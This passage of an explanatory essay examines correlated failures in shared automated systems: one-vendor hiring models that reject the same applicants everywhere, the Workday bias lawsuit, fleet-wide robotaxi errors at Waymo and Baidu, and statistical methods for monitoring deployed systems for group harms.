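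Adverse impact is grounds for an investigation but doesn't by itself make a procedure illegal. The researchers couldn't tell whether pymetrics could have built an equally useful model with a smaller gap. But their case for testing each position is strong, because the rule is meant for judging how an employer fills a job, and an applicant for one job isn't helped by higher selection rates for their group in other jobs. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but its official example appears to combine data from different employers, so a vendor could pass such an audit even if dozens of its clients' positions failed the rule.

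### Rejected for every position

The researchers then looked at people who had applied to several positions. Of those who applied to four, 10% got no recommendations, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten.

To judge whether these figures are high, the researchers compared them with the rate expected if applicants' results at different positions were independent. For an applicant to positions X, Y and Z, they replaced her three results with those of three randomly chosen people, one from each position's applicants, and calculated how often all three would be rejected. If every position rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, this baseline rate would be about 3% for four applications and 1 in 6,000 for ten. The researchers used each position's actual rejection rate, so their baseline values are somewhat different, but the observed rate was significantly higher than the baseline for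 every number of applications.

The figure for ten applications has attracted the most attention but is based on the least data. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% who got no recommendation are about 21 people, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 2.5% to 6%. The figure for four applications is based on 35,712 people, of whom roughly 3,600 got no recommendation. Neither figure includes the 84% of applicants who applied to only one position.

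Bommasani and colleagues compared the pymetrics data with an experiment by the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms and recorded which ones got a reply. Bommasani and colleagues treated applications with the same name and personal details as coming from one person. Among invented applicants with four applications, 28.9% heard from nobody, compared with the 33.3% expected if employers decided independently. With ten applications, the figures were 3.2% and 6.4%. Across all numbers of applications, the results were consistent with independent decisions. The researchers suggest that the excess in the pymetrics data may therefore be specific to having one provider assess everybody.

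Finally, the researchers ran a simulation, which is possible because a stored model always gives the same output for the same input. They randomly selected 1,000 applicants and had pymetrics score them with 495 of its models. The scoring worked for 939 applicants. None of them was rejected by every model, and the least successful was recommended by 52.

Because nobody applies for 495 jobs, the researchers also ran a more realistic analysis, in which each person could apply to any model that had assessed someone they shared a model with. This widened the average person's options from 1.23 models to 145. Applicants then had to apply to 25 models for the share with no recommendation to fall below one in a thousand, compared with 10 if the models' decisions were independent. In a sample of 939, one in a thousand is less than one person, so the figure of 25 depends heavily on a few very unlucky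 applicants. Someone recommended by only 52 of the 495 models would have about a 6% chance of getting no recommendation from 25 models picked at random, and about fifteen such people would be enough to keep the overall rate at one in a thousand.

### What else could explain the excess

Differences between applicants could explain this result, though demanding jobs can't, since the baseline already uses each position's own rejection rate. Suppose 12% of applicants suit these jobs badly, and every screener independently rejects them 90% of the time and everyone else 35% of the time. Screeners would then reject about 42% of applications overall. About 9% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four, and about 4% of people who applied to ten would be rejected from all ten. These are almost exactly the observed figures, even though the screeners share no software, data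 or scores. If a baseline ignores differences between applicants, their effect will look like correlation, just as it does when some test questions are hard for every AI model.

The researchers acknowledge they had no measure of applicants' quality. *Picking on the Same Person* had noted that some people can be justifiably rejected everywhere, such as would-be lawyers who haven't passed the bar exam. The simulation only partly addresses this objection. It shows that every applicant had a profile that some employer's model would recommend, but the recommendation may be for an unsuitable job, such as warehouse work in another country for a financial analyst in London.

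The experiment with invented applicants can't rule out this explanation either. Kline and colleagues designed their applications to be about equally appealing, so that any difference in replies would reflect race, sex or age. There was therefore hardly any reason for one invented applicant to fail everywhere, whoever did the screening. The researchers also list other differences between the two datasets. The invented applicants sought only entry-level jobs in the United States, and a mixture of people and programs screened them.

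Another possible cause is employers using the same model for several positions. The study counts positions, so someone who applies to ten may be applying to the same company several times. There were 1,746 positions but only 555 models, and the researchers found 42 models that different companies shared. Much of the reuse was therefore probably within companies. If one bank's model rejects an applicant for three similar openings, that doesn't exclude the applicant from the industry. Repeating the analysis with at most one position per employer would show how much this matters.

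The stored game results probably matter too. An applicant's results stayed on file for 330 days, and pymetrics reused them for every application in that time. Twelve of the games were the same for all positions. Someone who played badly because of a headache would have had those results used in every application for most of a year, even if no two employers used the same model. This is a harm of a shared system, but it comes from sharing a test rather than a decision rule, so a paper exam whose results went to every employer would cause it too.

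The published results don't show how much of the excess each cause explains. The effect of stored results would be fairly easy to isolate, since the records include dates. If people who replayed the games between applications were much less likely to be rejected everywhere than people who didn't, allowing applicants to replay them would solve much of the problem.

### Whether pymetrics resembles today's tools

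Another company bought pymetrics in August 2022, and its models predate the language models that now read many applications. The researchers warn that results for games may not carry over to software that screens resumes. Applicants' outcomes may vary more with resumes, because they can rewrite a resume for each job but couldn't change their stored game results. Outcomes may also vary less, because each pymetrics model was trained on a particular client's own employees, whereas employers who give the same language model similar instructions may get nearly the same ranking. Using different vendors might not reduce shared rejections much, since different companies' models made strongly correlated errors in the resume ratings that Kim and colleagues collected.

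The study therefore gives good evidence that one vendor's recommendations for the same person were more alike than chance would produce. It gives much weaker evidence that the vendor's software caused the extra similarity, and almost none about how common the problem is now.

### Mobley v. Workday

A California lawsuit may eventually produce evidence about a much larger vendor, Workday, which sells recruitment software to more than 11,500 organizations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its system and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

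A hundred rejections are weaker evidence than they seem. The plaintiffs cite testimony that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. At that rate, an applicant would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of being rejected 100 times in a row. But many people apply for jobs that are harder to get, and with a 2% chance of an offer each time, the chance of 100 straight rejections rises to 13%.

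So far, the court has ruled on points of law in the case but has not decided any of the facts. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that a software vendor can be liable as an employer's agent if employers give it traditional tasks such as rejecting candidates, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024). She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed those of disparate impact, which concern neutral practices that disproportionately harm a protected group. In March 2026, she held that job applicants, not just employees, can bring disparate impact claims over age, according to HR Dive (2026). Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reported that in June she let the plaintiffs proceed with a claim that the software penalizes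 signs of disability, such as gaps in employment. Workday denies all the allegations and says its tools look only at job qualifications.

The main dispute now is whether Workday's customers share a policy. In May 2025, Judge Lin provisionally allowed people over 40 to sue together. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that Lin accepted the plaintiffs' description of the software as a "unified policy" and rejected Workday's objection that its effects might vary between employers. The ruling came at an early stage, when the bar is low, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted that courts examine the evidence much more closely later.

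Workday asked for that closer look on November 10, 2026, when it moved to break up the group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. It also opposed a request to let potentially millions of applicants sue together over race, sex, age and disability discrimination. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says that two different companies built the three features at issue from different data, and that each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them. If so, Workday's customers are closer to a polyculture than the plaintiffs suggest, although two employers with the same feature and similar settings might still reject the same people.

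Workday also says the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. This isn't strong evidence, because people who join a lawsuit about rejections will have been rejected by most employers, whatever software those employers used. A fair comparison would need the results of everyone who applied. The records Workday has handed over contain no ages, so they can't show whether older applicants did worse. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

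### The missing data

The most direct test would put the same applicants through several kinds of screening. Researchers could take 1,000 people who had applied for similar jobs at ten employers and count how many of them all ten employers would reject under each of these arrangements:

- one vendor's models, using a single stored test result for each person
- the same models, with a new test for each application
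- ten different vendors' models
- ten human recruiters working separately

The difference between the first two counts would measure the effect of storing results, and the difference between the second and third would measure the effect of sharing a vendor. The recruiters' decisions would show whether people screened by humans are less likely to be rejected everywhere. The dermatologists' results give some reason to doubt that they are. With 1,000 people, a rate of 4% would have a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large difference.

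This test still wouldn't show whether the people rejected everywhere could have done the jobs. To find out, employers would have to interview a small random sample of the applicants their software rejects, hire those who do well, and track their performance. If these hires performed about as well as recommended applicants, the software would be excluding capable people. Researchers would also need to know how long rejected applicants stayed out of work, since a person rejected for ten positions through one vendor may find a job through another.

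Most of these records are available only to vendors and employers, who have little reason to share them. pymetrics shared its data voluntarily, under an agreement that let it remove confidential information but not block publication. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will discourage other vendors from sharing theirs. They suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers, as the European Union already does for very large online platforms.

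## What happens when a whole robotaxi fleet makes the same mistake?

Robotaxis that share a policy can make the same mistake in two ways. Every car can repeat one error on different days and in different places, as when Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses. Such an error can go unnoticed for weeks. Many cars can also face the same event at once, as when a power cut in San Francisco stalled robotaxis across the city. A stalled fleet can block streets within an hour. Waymo's cars still have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so these incidents matter mainly as evidence about how shared errors arise and whether one update can fix them.

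### Passing school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove past it while children could still have been crossing.

Waymo gave the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator. The cars already had a feature that kept them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 20, 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and move off to clear the road. The older feature hadn't caused this behavior before, so testing either part alone might not have revealed the problem.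 The recall covered 3,067 cars.

Developers sometimes choose the rule that later counts as an error. In early 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars because its "Full Self-Driving" test software let them roll through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour when they detected nobody nearby. Many human drivers do the same, and Tesla had deliberately allowed it. The company removed the rule with an update. Waymo never decided that its cars should pass school buses, but its own monitoring picked up the first known case on September 22, 2025, within days of the release reaching most of the fleet.

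NHTSA began its investigation that October after a video from Atlanta showed one car going around a bus. Because every Waymo car ran similar software and the fleet was covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought it highly likely that similar incidents had already happened. A video of one human driver would reveal little about human drivers in general. Austin's school district later documented 19 violations, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

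### Driving into closed lanes

Waymo's errors in freeway work zones were much more clustered. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases in which cars entered lanes or ramps that construction crews had closed. One happened in Phoenix on April 11, 2026, and five more on April 19, when cars drove past ramp-closure signs. The other seven happened in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18, when cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane.

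Twelve of the 13 errors fell on two days, which is the bunching that a high error correlation produces. If the errors had been independent and equally likely on each of the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, the chance of even three falling on the same day would have been less than one in five.

Some of the bunching may come from the closures themselves. If crews placed the cones badly on May 18, human drivers might have gone through the same gap. Waymo's explanation was about its cars, which it said failed to recognize the work zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. A count of human drivers who entered the same lanes would show how much the shared policy added to the bunching.

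Flooded roads exposed another shared error that spring. On higher-speed roads, a car that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane might slow down without stopping, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

### How a power cut stalled the fleet

On December 20, 2025, an outage cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark along major roads. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dark signals that day. Occasionally, a car asks a remote worker to confirm that it is making the safest choice. So many cars sent these requests at once that a backlog built up. Some cars waited in the street for answers, adding to traffic jams that police were already trying to clear.

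Waymo eventually paused its service in the area, directed the cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had few cars, and they had worked in smaller outages.

A simple model shows why a precaution can work in a small outage and fail in a large one. Suppose a city has 1,000 robotaxis and enough remote staff to answer 200 requests an hour. On an ordinary day, each car sends one request for every 50 hours of driving, so the staff receive 20 requests an hour. If a small outage makes 50 of the cars send a request every half hour, that adds 100 an hour, which the staff can still handle. If a large outage does the same to all 1,000 cars, they send 2,000 requests an hour, ten times what the staff can answer.

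The backlog doesn't grow forever, because a car that is waiting for an answer stands still and sends no new requests. It levels off when the cars still driving send requests only as fast as the staff answer them:

cars still moving = requests answered per hour × hours of driving between requests

With 200 answers an hour and half an hour between requests, only 100 cars are still moving. The other 900 are stopped, and each waits about four and a half hours for an answer.

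| Driving time between requests | Requests per hour if every car is moving | Cars moving once the backlog levels off | Cars stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hours | 20 | Nearly all | Almost none |
| 10 hours | 100 | Nearly all | Almost none |
| 2 hours | 500 | 400 | 600 |
| Half an hour | 2,000 | 100 | 900 |

The staff can keep up with one request per car every five hours, but above that rate the number of stopped cars rises quickly. In the worst case in the table, about 350 cars would be stopped after 15 minutes and nearly 800 after an hour. These figures are invented, and the real fleet evidently did better than the worst case, since it crossed so many dark intersections.

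Each request may have been sensible on its own. A car that is unsure about an intersection should probably check before crossing, and the answer would normally come quickly. The harm arose because many cars needed answers from the same small group of people at once, much like the earlier example of 1,000 cars taking the same side street.

Dividing the cars among ten companies wouldn't solve this by itself. If each company had 100 cars and a tenth of the staff, the outage would stop 90 cars at every company. It would help if some companies' cars could cross dark intersections without contacting staff, because those cars would keep moving. Human drivers make many mistakes at dark signals, but they don't have to wait for remote staff to respond.

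Waymo announced an update to reduce the number of requests. It would tell every car about regional power outages, so that cars could cross dark intersections more decisively. In the example, the company would otherwise need ten times as many staff to keep every car moving, and most would have little to do on ordinary days. But fewer requests also mean fewer chances for a person to catch a car's mistake. If the checks were preventing crashes, removing them could do more harm than a traffic jam, so Waymo would need to know how often its staff had changed a car's decision.

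### Treating each car as independent

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggested other ways the backlog might have grown. A company with too few staff can make the delays much worse by sorting and assigning requests badly. Smith also noticed that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, and argued that such a jam may be hard to clear if the company treats each car as independent instead of as part of a larger system.

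Suppose ten robotaxis are waiting in one lane, the one at the front was the last to send a request, and answering each request takes three minutes. A worker who answers requests in the order they arrived will spend the first 27 minutes on cars that can't move. If the worker starts with the front car, that car can leave after three minutes. The cars may run the same policy in both cases, so retraining it wouldn't fix this part of the problem.

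Smith also asked what a car should do while it waits. A car that pulls over safely causes much less trouble than one that stops in a traffic lane, however long the queue is. In San Francisco, emergency workers had to move some of the cars themselves. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's Department of Emergency Management, told a hearing in March 2026 that responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles" (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*).

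A similar jam formed on July 4, 2026, when dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the Presidio, a large park in San Francisco, as crowds left a fireworks show. The Golden Gate Bridge was closed and many people lost phone service. Some cars ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Waymo blamed extreme traffic congestion.

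Phil Koopman told the station that a car without a connection can't get help, and that a few dozen remote assistants couldn't free 100 cars at once. These problems need different solutions, because extra staff can't help a car they can't reach. It isn't clear which problem mattered more that night. Even a power-outage update that worked perfectly at dark signals might have done little for cars stuck in a crowd.

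### The Wuhan stoppage

On March 31, 2026, at least 100 robotaxis belonging to the Chinese company Baidu stopped on roads in Wuhan. The outage probably had little to do with a shared driving policy, though it looks like the San Francisco blackout. Police attributed the outage to a "system failure" and were still investigating the cause the next day, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

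*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated ring road. After half an hour, the passenger heard a recorded message attributing the problem to a "network issue," and a trip that normally takes 20 minutes took nearly two hours. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought that the cars had probably lost contact with Baidu's central system and that the driving software hadn't failed. This is an outside expert's inference, not an official finding.

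If Zhu is right, giving every car a different policy wouldn't have prevented the failure as long as they all depended on the same central system. In the same way, laptops from different companies all lose their connection when the office router breaks. Backup communication links would help, and so might running groups of cars from separate servers.

Every car in the fleet follows the same advance decision about what to do when it loses contact, and that decision may still have made the failure worse. Zhu said that cars should ideally pull over when something like this happens, but many stopped in traffic, and videos online appeared to show other vehicles hitting some of them from behind.

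The stoppage also affected companies that had nothing to do with it. A few weeks later, China suspended new permits for self-driving vehicles nationwide, as Gioino reported in May, so robotaxi companies could not add cars, begin new tests or expand to more cities. A policy shared across one fleet can therefore put the whole industry at risk, because regulators may respond to one company's failure by restricting every company.

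### Whether one update repairs every car

Waymo's school-bus recall supports part of the claim that a shared policy is easier to correct than many separate drivers. On October 30, 2025, the company decided to release a fix outside its normal schedule, and every affected car had it by November 17, 56 days after the first known incident. No campaign to change how people drive around school buses could have reached every driver that quickly. But the fault had also arrived through an update to the whole fleet.

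A fast update may not fix the problem. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether Waymo's school bus fix was adequate. It said most of the incidents it had identified happened after November 17, 2025, but it is keeping the total number confidential. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

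NHTSA's statement shows that incidents continued after the update, but the update may still have reduced them. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks before Waymo finished replacing it, and roughly 35 school weeks passed between then and the start of the query. If there had been ten incidents a week before the update and three a week afterward, the totals would have been 90 before and 105 after. Most incidents would then have followed the update even though the weekly number had fallen by 70%. Waymo was also adding cars, which gave the fleet more chances to meet a school bus. Some early incidents may have gone unreported because nobody was looking for them yet.

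Waymo received 12 citations linked to the original fault between September 25 and November 14, 2025, or about 1.7 a week. At that rate, it would have received about 34 in the roughly 20 school weeks from April to early November 2026. Waymo's count of zero for that period suggests a large improvement, if the count is complete and police and school districts were still watching as closely. NHTSA and Waymo could both be right if the first fix failed to prevent many incidents and later changes prevented most of them.

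One incident after the fix had a different cause from the one in the recall. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No," and the car drove past the bus. This account is preliminary and comes from the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

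Cars with the original fault moved because they calculated that they were in the way. In January, the car stopped correctly, then moved because a person gave it the wrong answer. An update could completely fix the first problem without affecting the second, so Waymo's cars could still be illegally passing school buses even after the fix had worked.

Five other vehicles passed the same bus while it was stopped, four of them before the Waymo car did. This suggests that human drivers set a low standard here, though it doesn't excuse the Waymo car. Waymo said that before deciding on the recall, its safety board had looked at how often human drivers pass school buses.

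### The work-zone fix

Waymo also fixed the work-zone problem quickly, but it came back. After the May incidents, the company restricted freeway driving, and on June 16, 2026, it began installing new software. The update was meant to help cars recognize work zones better, give them more weight than other hazards, and slow down when they might be in one. Every driverless car had the update by June 29.

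Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 more times from October 1 to November 9, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Nobody was hurt. California's motor vehicle department called the cars' freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. In late November the company was still working on a permanent fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

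There were 13 known incidents in 38 days before the June update and 11 in 40 days during the autumn. We can't tell from these counts how much the update helped, because the amount of freeway driving may have differed greatly between the two periods. Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, and its fleet grew from 3,871 cars in the June recall to 4,488 in the November one. Many incidents also came in clusters, and seven cars entering closed lanes on one day may be closer to one piece of evidence than seven. Still, the autumn incidents show that the June update didn't solve the problem.

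The freeway ban shows that a shared policy also lets a company keep every car away from the places where an error happens, even when engineers don't yet know how to fix it. A regulator couldn't realistically keep every human driver who misjudges work zones off the freeway. Waymo did something similar for flooded roads. According to NHTSA, the company had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by April 20, 2026, while a permanent remedy was still in development.

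Such restrictions slow trips that would have used a freeway, and some passengers may choose to drive themselves instead, which loses some of the robotaxi's safety benefit. They also work only if the company knows where the danger is. Waymo can keep its cars off freeways, but it would have to suspend much more of its service to avoid every school bus. Austin's school district had asked it to stop operating at certain times, and Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had done so or planned to.

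### What would show that a fix had worked

For school buses, the most useful figure would be a rate:

illegal passing rate = illegal passes ÷ encounters with stopped school buses

Waymo could calculate this from its own driving records for each software version and each cause. Including the number of encounters accounts for school holidays and fleet growth. Separating the causes would show whether an update had fixed the fault it targeted, and whether another problem, such as wrong answers from remote staff, had replaced it.

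As with chatbot updates, a gradual release allows a fair comparison between the old and new software. Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 stopped school buses a day, and the old version wrongly passes one in 500. If half the cars run the new version for nine school days, each version meets 4,500 buses, and the old one would be expected to pass about nine of them. If the old version passed nine and the new one passed none, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because if the two were equally bad, all nine passes would come from the old version only about once in 500 tries.

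Showing that an error has become very rare takes longer, so a week without errors after an update is only weak evidence that it has. By a standard rule, the highest plausible error rate after a run of encounters with no errors is about three divided by the number of encounters. To show that its cars pass fewer than one stopped bus in 10,000, the example fleet would need 30,000 encounters without a pass, which would take about 30 school days.

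Engineers can also run the new software on recordings of past incidents before releasing it. This is a good way to check that the original fault is gone, but once the car behaves differently than it did in the recording, engineers soon have to simulate how everyone else would have responded. They also need to test situations that differ from the recorded ones, because a car might learn to handle the exact pattern of cones from May 18 and still drive into a lane that a crew has closed another way. The tests should look for new errors too. For example, a car that is more willing to stay put for a school bus might also stay put when an ambulance needs to get past.

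None of these methods would help much in predicting how a fleet would handle the next blackout, because ordinary driving doesn't strain the whole fleet at once. Smith and the legal scholar Matt Wansley have called for emergency planning that covers lost communications and overwhelmed remote assistants. A company could test its plans by cutting the connection to 100 cars at a closed site, or by sending its staff simulated requests at ten times the normal volume. The useful measurements would be how many cars were still blocking a lane after ten minutes and how long an emergency vehicle would take to get through.

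## Can outcome monitoring find harms that no single decision shows?

One video of a robotaxi driving past a stopped school bus can start an investigation because the mistake is plain, but no single video can show that a fleet brakes late slightly more often for one group of pedestrians than for another. Outcome monitoring, which means tracking what happens to people after deployment, can find such a gap only by comparing rates over a very large number of encounters.

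### How many encounters a comparison needs

Suppose a fleet errs in 1.0 of every 10,000 encounters with one group and in 1.1 of every 10,000 with another. Analysts usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when the two rates are really equal. They also want a good chance of noticing a real gap, typically 80%. For error rates p₁ and p₂,

encounters per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1−p₁) + p₂(1−p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

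In the formula, 1.96 and 0.84 are the numbers of standard deviations that correspond to those two choices. The result is about 16.5 million encounters per group. After that many encounters, the fleet would have made about 1,650 errors with one group and 1,815 with the other, and the difference would be 2.8 times its typical chance variation.

Larger gaps need far less data because the formula squares the gap. The last column below assumes 750,000 encounters per group each month, about what Waymo's California rides would produce if each ride included one crossing.

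| Errors per 10,000 encounters | Encounters needed per group | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 1.1 | 16.5 million | 22 months |
| 1.0 and 1.2 | 4.3 million | 6 months |
| 1.0 and 1.5 | 785,000 | 1 month |
| 1.0 and 2.0 | 235,000 | 10 days |

These times are optimistic. If the second group made up only a tenth of pedestrians, detecting the smallest gap would take about 95 million encounters in total instead of 33 million, or more than five years. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, and a fleet's errors often aren't. If they came in bunches of ten, as when several cars enter the same badly marked lane, detecting the same gap would take ten times as many encounters.

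Deaths are rarer still. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organization RAND, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate that they were safe. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If driverless cars had the same rate F per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death would be (1−F)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives

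n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1−F) ≈ 3.0 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) concluded that it might be impossible to measure the cars' safety accurately until large numbers of them were on the road.

Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are close to that distance, but the calculation assumes no deaths. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to 578 million. For a group that suffers a tenth of all road deaths, the same test would take 2.75 billion miles even with no deaths in that group.

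The calculation also assumes a constant system used in a constant way, as the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini points out while defending Kalra and Paddock's conclusion (quoted in Derek Jones, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, 2025). But Waymo has updated its software many times over those miles.

Monitors can get an answer sooner by counting events that are more common than injuries, such as near-collisions or late braking. These counts are useful only if they correlate with injuries. A new version of the driving software that brakes hard more often might be more dangerous, or it might be detecting pedestrians that the old version missed.

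### Looking at the data every week

Anyone who suspects that a fleet is hurting people will want to look at the data before 22 months have passed, but each extra look raises the chance of a false alarm. An ordinary test allows a 5% chance of a false alarm at a single look. With five evenly spaced looks at accumulating data, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. With 20 looks it is about 25%, and an analyst who kept looking forever would eventually get one.

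*Who Drifted* (2026) measured false alarms in tests for whether an AI model that grades other models' answers has changed its standards. When nothing had changed, a standard test repeated on recent data raised false alarms in 75% of trials on one dataset and 67% on another. A test built for continuous checking raised them in 3% of trials and still caught most of the real changes.

One way to build such a test is the sequential likelihood-ratio test, which dates from the 1940s. Suppose a regulator would accept one error in 1,000 encounters but not one in 500. After each encounter, the analyst updates a ratio:

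ratio = chance of these results at the bad rate ÷ chance of these results at the acceptable rate

The ratio starts at 1. Every error doubles it, because an error is twice as likely at the bad rate. Every correct encounter multiplies it by 0.998/0.999, which lowers it by about a tenth of a percent. After 500 correct encounters it is 0.61, and an error would then raise it to 1.21.

If the fleet errs at the acceptable rate of once in 1,000 encounters, the average multiplier at each step is 0.001 × 2 + 0.999 × (0.998/0.999), which is exactly 1, so the ratio has no tendency to grow. By Ville's inequality, it then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often an analyst checks it. Raising the alarm at 20 therefore keeps the risk of ever giving a false alarm to at most 5%. If the fleet really errs once in 500 encounters, the ratio takes roughly 8,000 encounters on average to reach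 20.

This test requires the analyst to name both rates in advance. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, developed one that compares two groups without doing so. They imagine a skeptic who starts with $1 and bets that a system treats the groups differently. Take encounters in pairs, one from each group, and score an error as 1 and a correct decision as 0. After each pair,

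new wealth = old wealth × [1 + λ × (group B's score − group A's score)]

Here λ is the size of the bet, which the skeptic must choose before seeing the pair. It is 0.5 in every step below. In practice nearly every pair would contain no errors, so a real run would have thousands of rows like the first.

| Pair | Group A | Group B | Multiplier | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | Correct | 1 | $1.00 |
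| 2 | Correct | Error | 1.5 | $1.50 |
| 3 | Correct | Error | 1.5 | $2.25 |
| 4 | Error | Correct | 0.5 | $1.13 |
| 5 | Correct | Error | 1.5 | $1.69 |

If the groups have equal error rates, gains and losses are equally likely, so the skeptic can't expect to profit. The chance of ever reaching $20 is again at most 5%, so reaching it is good evidence of a gap. In the actual method, λ starts at zero and adjusts to earlier results. It can become negative, which means the skeptic is betting that group A does worse.

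Chugg and colleagues tried the method on credit, census and insurance data, using models they knew to be unfair. At any given rate of false alarms, it almost always detected the unfairness soonest. Repeating an ordinary test without correcting for the repetition was faster in a few cases, but only when it raised false alarms more than half the time.

Even with betting, small gaps take a lot of data to find. With error rates of 1.0 and 1.1 in 10,000, even a skeptic who knew the best bet in advance would need about 12.6 million pairs on average to reach $20. But betting lets the company start without guessing the size of the gap. If group B's error rate turned out to be double group A's, the best bet would reach $20 after about 180,000 pairs, and the company could stop there.

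An auditor can also ignore trivial gaps by testing whether the difference exceeds some tolerance. This test takes longer, because the time needed depends on how far the true gap lies above the tolerance. If the gap is three percentage points and the tolerance is one, the test takes roughly twice as long as a test for any gap at all.

### Comparing a system with its own past

Some monitors look for a change instead of a gap. *KAISEN* (2026) describes one for medical risk models, which follows the difference in error rates between patients with commercial insurance and patients who have none or rely on Medicaid, the US program for people on low incomes. For each new window of 1,200 patients, it updates a running total:

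total = the larger of 0 and (previous total + current gap − usual gap − 0.005)

The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches 0.15. If the gap suddenly widened by 0.035, each window would add 0.03 after the deduction of 0.005, and the alarm would come at the fifth window. Random ups and downs mostly cancel, because the deduction keeps pulling the total back toward zero.

The "usual gap" comes from the system's first eight windows, so the monitor would not flag a model that had treated uninsured patients worse since its first day unless the gap widened. This kind of test suits faults introduced by an update. To find a bias present at launch, analysts have to compare the groups with each other.

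Late or missing outcomes also make monitoring harder. An employer may take a year to learn whether a new hire is any good, and it never learns how a rejected applicant would have done. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) discusses newer tests that respond only to changes that worsen performance, so harmless changes don't trigger an expensive response. It adds that tests designed for continuous checking had not yet been used to judge whether a company has enough evidence to satisfy its overseers.

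### Reports from the people affected

Outsiders rarely have a company's records of every encounter, but they may have complaints. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, show how to look for group harm using only reports and the make-up of the population that uses the system. Their test checks whether a group files more than its share of reports. It relies on a simple relation:

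share of reports ÷ share of population = relative harm × relative reporting

Relative harm is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. Relative reporting is the number of reports the group files per harm, divided by the average number. Multiplying the two gives the group's share of reports divided by its share of users. Suppose a group makes up 10% of users and files 20% of reports, so this ratio is 2. If the group files at most 1.25 times as many reports per harm as average, its rate of harm must be at least 1.6 times the average. If it might file twice as many, its rate of harm may be no higher than average.

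An analyst can also make the opposite mistake and miss a real harm. If a group is harmed twice as often as others but is half as likely to report it, its share of reports will match its share of the population. Dai and colleagues don't claim to measure reporting habits from the reports alone. An analyst has to assume a limit on how much reporting rates differ between groups, or estimate the difference from other data.

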